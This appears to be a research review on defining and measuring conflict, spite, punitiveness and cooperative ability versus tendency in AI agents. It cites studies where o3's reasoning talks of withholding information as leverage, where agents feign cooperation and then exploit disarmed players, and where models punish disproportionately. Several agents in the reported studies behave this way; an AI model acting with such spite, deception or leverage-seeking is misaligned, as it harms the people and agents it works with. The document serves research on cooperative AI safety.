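Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* takes the first approach. It defines "costly conflict" as an outcome for which there is an alternative that all the agents involved would prefer. Because the definition is based on the actual outcome, a reasonable gamble that ends in war still counts.

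*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines "conflict" as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not on the Pareto frontier. This covers overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits. The definition is slightly wider than Clifton's because it includes an outcome of (3, 3) when (3, 5) was available, although Row has no reason to prefer the alternative. Both definitions count it as conflict when two players in the Stag Hunt hunt hare and get 3 each instead of 4, even though neither has harmed the other.

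The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to keep AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, also studies motives for doing harm. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor defines three traits for the group:

- Spite is a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences.
- Vengefulness is spite toward agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it.
- Punitiveness is a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately.

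Spite and vengefulness are properties of an agent's objective, while punitiveness is a pattern of behaviour that could come from vengefulness, imitation of people or miscalculation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* also includes spite toward particular groups, and excludes punishment used only as a means to something else, such as deterrence.

### Four test cases

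The table applies both definitions to four acts by Row. The changes in payoff are relative to Row's peaceful alternative, with Column's move held fixed.

| Row's act | Change for Row | Change for Column | Avoidable loss? | Costly harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight in Chicken and crashes | −1 | −5 | Yes | Only if Row expected the crash |
| Exploits a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma | +2 | −3 | No | No, Row gains |
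| Takes 3 units in a zero-sum contest | +3 | −3 | No | No, Row gains |
| Pays 1 to cut Column's payoff by 3 | −1 | −3 | Yes, judged by payoffs | Yes |

A selfish driver in Chicken goes straight if it thinks the other driver will swerve with probability above 1/3. If it guesses wrong and they crash, it has harmed itself as well as the other driver, but not out of spite.

Neither definition counts exploiting a cooperator or taking units in a zero-sum contest as conflict, because both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier and Row profits from both. Now suppose Row must spend 1 to seize the 3 units, so that it gains 2 and Column loses 3. Both would be better off if Column handed over 2.5. The seizure is now an avoidable loss, but the improvement consists of Column giving in to robbery.

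The last case depends on whose standard the evaluator uses. Suppose Row's objective is its own payoff minus β times Column's, where β is the reverse of an altruism weight. Giving up 1 unit of its own payoff to cut Column's by 3 changes Row's objective by 3β − 1, so Row prefers this when β is above 1/3. If Row's only other option is to do nothing, no available outcome is better for both agents by their own standards, so the harm is not an avoidable loss in those terms.

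Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* avoids this problem by defining "conflict" as what is costly "by our lights", such as a war that destroys resources people value. An evaluator can do the same by comparing the payoffs for the people the agents represent and ignoring what the agents themselves want.

Spite also leaves more room for agreement than the two-option case suggests. If Column can pay Row an amount t to leave it alone, Row's objective rises by (1 + β)t, because Row gains t and Column loses it. With β at 1/2, the attack is worth 0.5 to Row, and so is a payment of 1/3. Any payment between 1/3 and 3 is better for both than the attack. Only under what Clifton calls pure spite, where Row cares only about lowering Column's payoff, is there no such payment. Row would then demand the full 3, and Column would gain nothing by paying.

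### Harm compared with what?

Since exploiting a cooperator isn't costly to the exploiter, an evaluator who wants to catch it needs a measure of harm that leaves out the cost. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, supply one. They compare a person's utility with what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action:

harm = the expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

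A player who exploits a cooperator does 3 units of harm if the default is cooperation, but none if the default is defection, because its action then matches the default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) also compare outcomes with a default, and they consider it a strength of their definition that people can disagree about which default is right. For example, if diagnostic software misses a tumour, the family and the hospital may disagree about whether the patient was harmed, because the family compares the result with a human diagnosis and the hospital compares it with its usual policy of relying on the software.

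Taking the maximum with 0 stops benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but half of those killed by the second would have lived without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0. Like a survival rate, the previous section's comparison with a selfish benchmark lets gains cancel losses. An agent that raises its partner's payoff by 3 half the time and lowers it by 3 the other half scores 0 on average, although its expected harm is 1.5.

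A simple comparison with the default can also miss harms. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to destroy anyway. The refugees would have died either way, so by this comparison the drone did no harm. Their own definition is based on what actually caused the deaths, which allows some facts to be held fixed, such as that the rebels never attacked. It can therefore attribute the harm to the drone.

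Richens and colleagues also let an agent weigh harm separately, by maximising a person's utility minus λ times the harm. They call an agent with a negative λ harm-seeking. But utility already counts each unit of harm once, so an agent with λ at −0.5 still dislikes harm, only half as much as it likes an equal benefit. It wants harm for its own sake only when λ is below −1. A spiteful agent differs in that it also dislikes seeing the other do well.

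### Why rational agents waste what they could share

Clifton asks why agents that maximise expected utility would reach an outcome they would all like to change, and gives three main causes.

One cause of conflict is private information that an agent has reason to hide. Suppose Row and Column dispute something worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 20 (invented figures). Column has a 70% chance of being weak, in which case it would win half the time, and a 30% chance of being strong, in which case it would win 80% of the time. A weak Column expects 30 from fighting, so it accepts any demand up to 70. A strong Column expects 60, so it accepts only demands up to 40. Row gets 40 for certain by demanding 40, but 49 on average by demanding 70, so it demands 70, and they fight if Column is strong.

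A strong Column could avoid the fight by proving its strength, but the proof might reveal military secrets. Clifton suggests that AI agents could let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires.

Another cause is an inability to make binding promises. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example, but the same problem can make a fair compromise fail. Two countries that both claim an indivisible holy site might agree to draw lots for it, but the loser then has no reason to accept the result unless something forces it to. A country may also attack a rising neighbour because the neighbour cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength.

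The third cause is miscoordination, as when each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve. Binding promises don't solve this and can make it worse, since each side may commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to. Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements can limit the damage.

Clifton argues informally that these causes cover all but a few unlikely cases, once we add disputes over things that nobody can divide or raffle and agents that settle into a bad equilibrium. The argument applies only to agents that maximise expected utility. Language models also make ordinary mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, found the best action and then submitted a random mixture. A fight between two models may therefore have none of these causes.

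### How spite narrows the room for agreement

Preferences can make all three causes more dangerous. Take the same dispute over 100, and suppose both sides know that each would win half the time. Each expects 30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. If each also subtracts β times the other's payoff, the range of acceptable splits shrinks:

| β for both sides | Shares for Row that both prefer to fighting |
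|---|---|
| 0 | Between 30 and 70 |
| 1/4 | Between 38 and 62 |
| 1/2 | Between 43.3 and 56.7 |
| 1 | None, though both would accept exactly 50 |

Two moderately spiteful agents can still make peace, but smaller mistakes can lead them to fight. If Row overestimates by 10 what Column will accept, an opening demand that would have been safe between selfish agents may now start a fight. Clifton calls preferences with this effect conflict-prone. A taste for risk is also conflict-prone, because a fight is a gamble between gaining 80 and losing 20. Apart from pure spite, the most extreme case is unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement.

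Training could produce such preferences unintentionally. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents, they reward something close to β = 1, at which an agent will accept losing 1 to make an opponent lose 3. Center on Long-Term Risk describes other routes. Spite may benefit an agent because opponents give way if they believe it will fight no matter how much it loses. An agent may also copy vengeful people. Or it may learn Grim-style punishments that are never triggered in training, so training never corrects their harshness.

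The group suggests selecting agents by their absolute scores and replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills. But a less spiteful agent may receive worse offers, since others have less to fear from it. The group expects this effect to be small, partly because opponents may not know how spiteful the agent is.

### Measuring lost welfare

A tester can measure avoidable loss from outcomes and payoffs alone. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which language models shared fishing grounds, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

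*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on a small game. In one, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The main score is the share of cases in which a model's choice leads to the highest total payoff. The models failed to achieve this in 39% of cases. The table shows their scores on four of the games.

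| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 98% | 18% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% |
| Stag Hunt | 57% | 70% | 85% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 47% | 68% | 57% |

The average is the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Bach or Stravinsky, but models fail in the first by defecting and in the second by going to different concerts, which benefits nobody. Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually hunted stag in the Stag Hunt, as a selfish player who trusts its partner would. Its scores give no evidence that it wanted to hurt anyone. Changing the rules raised the share of good outcomes by up to 31%, with mediation working best, so at least some of the loss came from the situation.

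The score also differs from Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict. It counts the exploitation of a cooperator as a failure, even though that outcome is on the Pareto frontier. In Chicken, a model can often succeed by bullying, because the score uses total payoff. Cobben and colleagues also calculated the smallest payoff and a product of gains. All three measures agreed in 90% of scenarios, and every disagreement was in Chicken.

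### Testing for spite

Defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is never evidence of spite, because a selfish player would do the same. Affonso labels Google's Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because, in repeated play, they cooperated after fewer than 3% of their partners' defections, compared with 4 to 9% for most Claude models. These rates don't justify the label, because the gap is small and some of the programs the models faced never stopped defecting.

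A better test lets the agent hurt someone at a loss to itself. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports such a test with people. Each token a participant spent destroyed 5 tokens of another person's bonus, and nobody gained. A selfish participant would spend nothing, while one with β above 1/5 would spend tokens. But the experiment studied resentment of people who had looked up answers from a language model, so it bears more on the punishment of perceived cheats than on spite toward people in general.

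*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test for models. The model and its partner start with 100 points each, and each can give up 50 so that the other gains 100. The model gives and the partner does not, which leaves them with 50 and 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. The game ends there, so a selfish model has nothing to gain from deterrence. A model might still remove the points out of spite, vengefulness or envy, or because it believes in punishing cheats.

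A tester can separate these motives by varying the partner's past behaviour and wealth, and whether anyone will learn of the choice. The next table shows which motives, if strong enough, could lead an agent to lower its own payoff by 1 to cut its partner's by 3.

| Partner and setting | Spite | Vengefulness | Envy | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent and poorer, in private | Yes | No | No | No |
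| Innocent and much richer, in private | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Past cheat and poorer, in private | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Past cheat and poorer, in public, with more rounds to come | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Accepting a lower payoff to hurt a poorer partner who has done nothing wrong is the clearest sign of general spite, though a preference for being further ahead could also explain it.

Some existing measures can miss this. In the questionnaire from *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), a subject makes six choices about dividing points with another person, and the average division is converted into an angle. Subjects below −12.04° count as competitive. At that boundary, the other person gets about 2 points below 50 for every 10 points above 50 that the subject keeps. The angle can show that a subject is willing to hurt the other person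 without showing why.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates an altruism weight that can't go below 0 and a separate inequality weight that can be positive or negative. Suppose an agent gives up 1 to reduce its partner's payoff by 3. If the agent is ahead, a taste for inequality can explain the choice, because the gap grows by 2. If the agent is well behind, a dislike of inequality can explain it, because the gap shrinks by 2. A spiteful agent would make this choice in both positions, and no single value of the inequality weight would explain both.

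### Testing for excessive punishment

Punitiveness is harder to measure because some punishment is useful. A player who defects once against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of about 2.2 in the next round cancels the gain. If the punisher notices only one defection in ten, the penalty has to be about 22. An observer who doesn't know how often the punisher notices defections can't tell whether a penalty of 22 is excessive.

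The benefits of punishment also vary. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, report on 7,100 people who played a group contribution game under 360 sets of conditions. Allowing punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Longer games made punishment more effective, by an amount that depended on whether players could communicate. An agent that punishes the same way everywhere may therefore raise payoffs in some groups and lower them in others.

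Language models do seem to punish too readily in some tests. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had models and people watch one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the trial, to wipe out the divider's earnings. The four models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, punished more often than people did and were generally less sensitive to how many points punishing required. Their punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, where punishment took all 16 of the divider's points for keeping 1 more than an equal share.

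This looks disproportionate, but the game only let a model take away everything or nothing, even if it would have taken away just 1 point given the option. Asking participants to report their emotions also increased punishment, so part of the result came from the way the researchers measured it. Models also differ from one another. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), GPT models punished very unfair splits more often than people did, DeepSeek-V3 punished largely regardless of how much it had to give up to do so, and Qwen-2.5 seldom punished.

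Taylor proposes checking such tests against one another, slightly varying their wording and seeing which best predicts behaviour in new settings. These checks cannot confirm what a model would do in a conflict between powerful AI systems, because nobody can stage such a conflict realistically.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted its empirical work from measuring these traits to studying how they arise and how to steer them. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers sadism and other motives for causing suffering outside conflict. The agenda treats a model's character as a persona, a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the text the model learned from, so training that reinforces one trait may bring in others. In one experiment that the center lists among its work, researchers trained models only to write insecure code, and the models went on to give malicious advice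 on unrelated subjects. A developer who has tested a model for spite would therefore need to repeat the test after further training, even if that training had nothing to do with other agents.

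## Ability to cooperate and tendency to cooperate

An agent may fail to cooperate because it lacks the ability or the inclination. Its cooperative capability is its ability to reach mutually beneficial outcomes. Its cooperative disposition, or propensity, is how it tends to act when it can choose whether to cooperate. A developer needs to know which is lacking, because training in strategy could help an incapable agent but might make an unwilling one better at exploiting its partners.

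### From skills to tendencies

Dafoe and colleagues concentrated on capabilities when they proposed the field of cooperative AI in 2020. They named four and illustrated them with self-driving cars:

- understanding others, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car
- communicating, such as warning the cars behind about debris on the road
- making commitments, such as a credible promise to keep moving if another driver makes room
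- building institutions, such as a system of congestion charges

Agents can also use these skills to exclude or coerce others. In the game of Chicken, a driver who can make credible commitments might use them to reach a fair agreement, or might lock its steering wheel to force the other driver to swerve. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop measures of the capabilities behind coercion, some of which are also essential for cooperation.

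The Cooperative AI Foundation has called for research on tendencies and capabilities separately. Its call on propensities concerns what a system "tends to do", such as valuing a particular kind of fairness or seeking influence over other agents. In a companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation covers what a system "can do" and favours measures that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave both subjects especially high priority. The foundation's June 2026 call, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, instead prioritises testbeds, networks of agents, infrastructure and oversight. Its programme on networks, *The Science of Agent Networks*, still includes research on how individual agents' capabilities and propensities affect whole populations.

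An agent that could share information may never choose to, so what a system "can do" needs a more exact definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". To apply this account, a tester has to know when the agent is trying.

Propensities also need a different kind of scale. Standard models of test results use a logistic curve, on which more ability always means a better chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a bi-logistic curve, which can rise and then fall, and predicts performance better by including propensities. Such a curve would suit forgiveness, since both too little and too much do harm. However, the paper covered only four propensities, which have little to do with cooperation. They are a preference between red and blue,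 risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows little about, according to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which proposes a generic set of propensities for use across different problems.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the fullest formal treatment. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, whose objective may differ from the principal's payoff. Control fails when an agent serves its principal badly, and cooperation fails when the agents work badly together. Either failure can come from poor alignment or poor capability, so there are four measures, each from 0 to 1.

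| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best response |
| Collective | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's | How much of the welfare lost to selfish play the agents recover |

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn has a payoff of 6 and the beachfront road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road.

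| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

To measure an agent's individual capability, a tester holds the other agents' policies fixed and works out the best and worst results the agent could get. Individual capability is how far up this range the agent's actual result lies. A car that should take the autobahn but takes the wrong road 10% of the time has an individual capability of 0.9.

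The autobahn is each car's best response whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both take it and average welfare is 3. If they take different roads, the average is 4, the highest possible. Collective capability is the share of this gap that the agents close:

collective capability = (w − wε) / (w\* − w₀)

Here w is the average welfare the agents achieve, w\* is the highest possible average, and w₀ is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium. The remaining term, wε, is the lowest average that could result if each agent played selfishly but made mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. If the cars make no mistakes, wε and w₀ are both 3. Cars that split up on half their journeys and both take the autobahn on the rest then average 3.5, which gives them a collective capability of 0.5.

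Incompetence can produce the same score. Suppose car 1 always takes the autobahn and car 2 tosses a coin. They again split up on half their journeys and average 3.5. Car 2's individual capability is 0.5, but wε is still 3, so the pair's collective capability is again 0.5, although neither car is trying to coordinate. Two agents that toss coins in the Prisoner's Dilemma average 2.25, which gives them a collective capability of 0.625.

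A tester who has only records of the cars driving together can't identify the coin-tosser by measuring individual capability, because deliberate cooperation can also look like a blunder. A car that deliberately gives way to another on the autobahn takes the worse of its two options, getting 2 when it could have had 3.

### Measuring alignment

Sourbut and colleagues remove the arbitrary units from two sets of preferences before comparing them. In their experiments, they subtract a player's average payoff from each of its payoffs, then divide each result by the square root of the sum of the squared results. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's adjusted numbers and the principal's. If car 1's passenger prefers the beachfront and has the same payoffs as the car but with the two roads swapped, the car's individual alignment is about 0.18.

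Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with the group's total, giving more weight to agents whose payoffs vary more. The table shows collective alignment for the car example and the four games introduced earlier.

| Game | Collective alignment | Average welfare in worst equilibrium | Highest average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.08 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 0.26 | 1.67 | 3 |
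| Stag Hunt | 0.29 | 3 | 4 |
| Two cars | 0.35 | 3 | 4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Bach or Stravinsky has the highest alignment, but its players can still lose more than half the available welfare by going to different concerts. The collective measure also depends on the units of the payoffs. If Row's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are multiplied by 10, collective alignment rises from 0.08 to 0.70, because the group's total then depends mostly on Row's payoffs.

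### Required properties and the welfare theorem

Sourbut and colleagues set five requirements for the measures:

- The four measures can take any combination of values.
- Individual alignment is 1 only if agent and principal have identical preferences, and 0 only if they have opposite ones. Collective alignment is 1 only if all the players have identical preferences.
- Agents with full individual and collective capability achieve the highest possible welfare for themselves. If each is also fully aligned with its principal, they achieve it for the principals too.
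- If collective alignment is 1, all the players can get their favourite outcome at once.
- Rescaling payoffs without changing anyone's preferences leaves the individual measures unchanged. The collective measures stay the same under changes that preserve the ranking of outcomes by total welfare.

They prove that their measures meet these requirements, with an extra condition on the third. Suppose the payoffs of car 1's passenger are 10 times the car's payoffs, which doesn't change that passenger's preferences. For the cars, both ways of splitting up have a total payoff of 8. For the passengers, the total is 62 if car 1 gets the autobahn and only 26 if car 2 does. Perfectly capable and aligned agents could choose either, so the principals are sure only of an outcome on their Pareto frontier. To guarantee the principals the highest welfare, the agents' payoffs must give each principal the same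 relative weight as the principals' own payoffs do.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the highest possible:

shortfall ≤ misalignment + r × [(w₀ − wε) + (1 − collective capability) × (w\* − w₀)] + remainder

The misalignment term grows as agents' preferences depart from their principals'. The first part in the square brackets covers individual mistakes, and the second covers failure to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals', and the remainder covers unequal conversion rates between pairs. If the cars share their passengers' payoffs and make no individual mistakes, only the cooperation term is left. With a collective capability of 0.5, that term equals 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5, the gap between 3.5 and 4.

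Even well-controlled agents can produce poor outcomes if they lack the ability to cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every agent serves its principal perfectly and plays its best response, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the available welfare. This can happen even when the agents' preferences are almost identical, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two agents that undercut each other's quality. In some games, small individual mistakes can do as much damage.

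### Estimating the measures

Sourbut and colleagues tested how much each measure matters by generating random games with about ten outcomes and varying one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, but alignment affected it more than capability did, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's bounds became looser.

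They then tried to estimate the measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because a tester can compare the agents' preferences over any outcomes that occur. Measuring capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, and agents with fixed abilities may never reveal this. The tester also has to observe the agents both alone and together, since neither kind of performance predicts the other.

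Even then, the method gives only an upper limit. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest average welfare observed when the agents act together, divided by the highest. If both cars take the autobahn on every journey, the lowest and highest averages are both 3. The limit is therefore 1, which excludes no possible value, although the cars' true collective capability is 0.

### Whose capability is it?

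Collective capability is a single number for the whole group. Suppose a car can agree on routes by radio with other cars of its brand, but not with cars of another brand. With its own brand it averages 4, for a collective capability of 1. With a selfish car from the other brand it averages 3, for a collective capability of 0. The car is the same in both cases, so neither figure describes the car by itself. An evaluator could average over many partners, but the result would depend on the partner population. Dafoe and colleagues' four skills are easier to attribute to one agent, though a skill such as communication is of little use if no other agent understands the signals.

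Another approach is to treat the group itself as an agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) do this when modelling the group as a single rational, goal-directed agent successfully predicts its behaviour. One of their examples is a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" scores highly, and the critic learns to predict rewards accurately. Together they behave like one agent that maximises the reward, although neither does so alone.

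Every policy is rational for an agent indifferent between all outcomes, so this test would be too easy to pass if any objective were allowed. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. The idea could explain how a group has abilities that none of its members has. However, *The Science of Agent Networks* describes existing definitions of collective agency as either needing infeasibly many observations and interventions or relying on abstractions that are hard to use in practice.

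### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, also measures cooperative capabilities by how much social welfare the agents attain. It defines these capabilities as skills that help agents achieve goals they share. The benchmark adapts Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. The original game has one winner, so one player's gain is another's loss. In the new version, each country earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a disarmed country is easier to attack.

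In a simplified version of the game, Mukobi and colleagues prove that there are equilibria in which all players disarm, and that disarming earlier is better for everyone. If the players wait until the last year to disarm, there is no time left for an attack. Disarming earlier requires more skill, because the players must be able to rearm and punish an attacker together.

The researchers had seven copies of a model play one another for ten in-game years and scored the result by multiplying the countries' average yearly points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 lowest, and many models did no better than random play. To measure exploitability, the researchers then replaced one or two players with agents that pretended to cooperate, seized territory once the others had disarmed, and finally disarmed themselves to collect points. Even one such agent could profit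 at the others' expense. The experiments used 2023 models and only five games per condition, so they give little indication of how current models would play.

Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the capability to punish defectors. The models' messages also suggest a tendency to trust too readily, since they kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began. A player who can organise a defence but is too trusting would get the same score as one who can't. A tester could distinguish the two by telling the models that an attack was coming and seeing whether they defended themselves.

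### Tilli's list of agent properties

Cecilia Tilli proposes measuring many separate properties of agents instead of giving each agent one cooperation score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which Tilli wrote in 2025 using the results of a workshop, lists 27 properties in five groups.

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Alignment, altruism, positional preferences (including spite), impartiality between partners, discounting of future rewards |
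| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind, judging others' trustworthiness, self-awareness, assumptions about unknown agents |
| Communication and commitments | Transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
| Norms | Expecting reputation to matter, understanding norms, following norms, upholding norms by sanctioning others, establishing institutions |
| Strategy | Goal-directedness, consistency, rationality and decision theory, identifying equilibria, seeking Pareto improvements, assessing coalitions, exploitability |

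Many of the listed properties can be either capabilities or propensities. An agent may be able to deceive but seldom do so, or it may often try to deceive and fail. Tilli doesn't claim that these properties are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. For example, credibility helps an honest agent keep a bargain, but it also helps a bully make a threat.

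The proposal requires research to measure how strongly an agent has a property and to find out how that property affects outcomes when agents interact. A developer who knew only that a model was good at assessing coalitions couldn't tell whether this would help everyone or just the coalition's members. The properties also overlap, since making a credible promise usually requires knowing what the other agent will believe. Tilli acknowledges that earlier results might become obsolete if researchers had left out or badly defined an important property.

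Tilli's 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, distinguishes properties that a tester can observe in an isolated agent from those that appear only in interaction. A tester could measure an agent's discounting by offering it a choice between rewards now and later, but testing impartiality requires at least two partners that differ in some irrelevant way. This distinction may help settle which properties belong to an agent, though according to the 2025 list, an agent may show a property in one group and not in another.

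### Inability, unwillingness and incompetence

An agent that withholds help may be unwilling to give it, or may not have understood that anyone needed it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable, because a policy doesn't uniquely determine both an agent's goals and how well it plans. An agent that always defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma could be a perfect planner trying to maximise its payoff, or a planner that tries to minimise its payoff but always chooses the action that maximises it. The two would also behave identically in every other game.

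The second description is implausible, but to reject it, the tester has to assume something about what the agent wants or how it reasons that observation alone can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough, because some simple explanations are also badly wrong.

Apparent cooperation is ambiguous too. Tilli warns that language models may cooperate out of "strategic incompetence", because they aren't yet good at pursuing goals, and that testers may mistake this for evidence of safety. GPT-4o's random mixing of actions in CoopEval is one example. A more competent successor with the same objective might defect every time, in which case cooperation rates would fall as models improved.

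### Tests that separate ability from tendency

A tester can separate an agent's ability to cooperate from its tendency to cooperate by changing its instructions. The agent could play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with no stated goal, then with instructions to maximise the total payoff, and then with instructions to maximise its own payoff.

| No stated goal | Told to maximise the total | Told to maximise its own payoff | Likely explanation |
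|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Able to cooperate but not inclined to |
| Defects | Defects | Defects | Perhaps unable to cooperate |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Able and inclined to cooperate |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Perhaps incompetent, or cooperating out of habit |

This design assumes that the agent adopts the goal it receives, which it may not. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told ten copies of a model to maximise their total revenue and gave each copy different pieces of information. To complete a task, a copy needed four pieces, most of which it had to request from others. Sharing was free, and the sender kept the information it shared. A selfish agent would therefore be indifferent between sharing and withholding, and any positive altruism weight would make it share.

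To locate the failures, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the software sent every useful request, and the models decided whether to answer. In another, the software answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks. For five of the eight models, the table gives the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed by a simple, fully cooperative program.

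| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it only had to answer requests but poorly when it had to make them, so it seems willing to help but bad at asking. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem. It did almost perfectly when others' answers were automatic, which shows that it could request information and submit tasks.

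Other evidence suggests that o3 was partly unwilling. About 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of Claude Sonnet 4's. When Yadav and colleagues added a bonus for sharing, worth 10% of a task's value, o3's output almost tripled, even though the bonus gave it only a reason to share and didn't make it more capable.

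The case against o3-mini is much weaker. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when requests became automatic, which Yadav and colleagues classify as a failure to cooperate. But only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such language, and it still answered about three quarters of requests. It also submitted just 61% of the tasks it was ready to complete, down from 95%. An agent gains nothing by holding back finished tasks, so selfishness doesn't explain this. The volume of automatic requests may have overloaded it.

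GPT-5 mini is also hard to classify. It did well only when answers were automatic, which suggests a weak tendency to cooperate, but step-by-step instructions raised its output by 99%, while the bonus raised it by 75%. The instructions told it to send information when asked, so they could have changed what it treated as the goal as well as how well it followed the procedure.

A tester could check for overload by gradually increasing the number of automatic requests. An unwilling model should withhold information even when it receives only a few requests. An overloaded model should answer a few requests but start to fail, both at answering and at its own tasks, as the number grows.

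## How cooperativeness depends on the game and the partners

Suppose an agent plays ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas using tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. It cooperates in all ten rounds with another tit-for-tat player, but in only one round with a partner that always defects. If 90% of its partners play tit for tat and 10% always defect, it cooperates 91% of the time. If the shares are reversed, the same policy cooperates 19% of the time. An agent that chooses by coin toss in every round cooperates half the time in either population. Tit for tat therefore has a higher cooperation rate than the coin-tosser in the first population and a lower one in the second.

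### Averaging over games and partners

One way to deal with this is to make the games and partners part of the definition. A tester chooses a distribution of games, D, and a partner population, P. An agent's cooperativeness is then its expected score over both:

cooperativeness(π) = E[s(G, π, ρ)], with G drawn from D and ρ drawn from P

Here π is the agent's policy, G is a game and ρ stands for the partners' policies. The score s can be any measure the tester chooses, such as the agent's cooperation rate or the total payoff.

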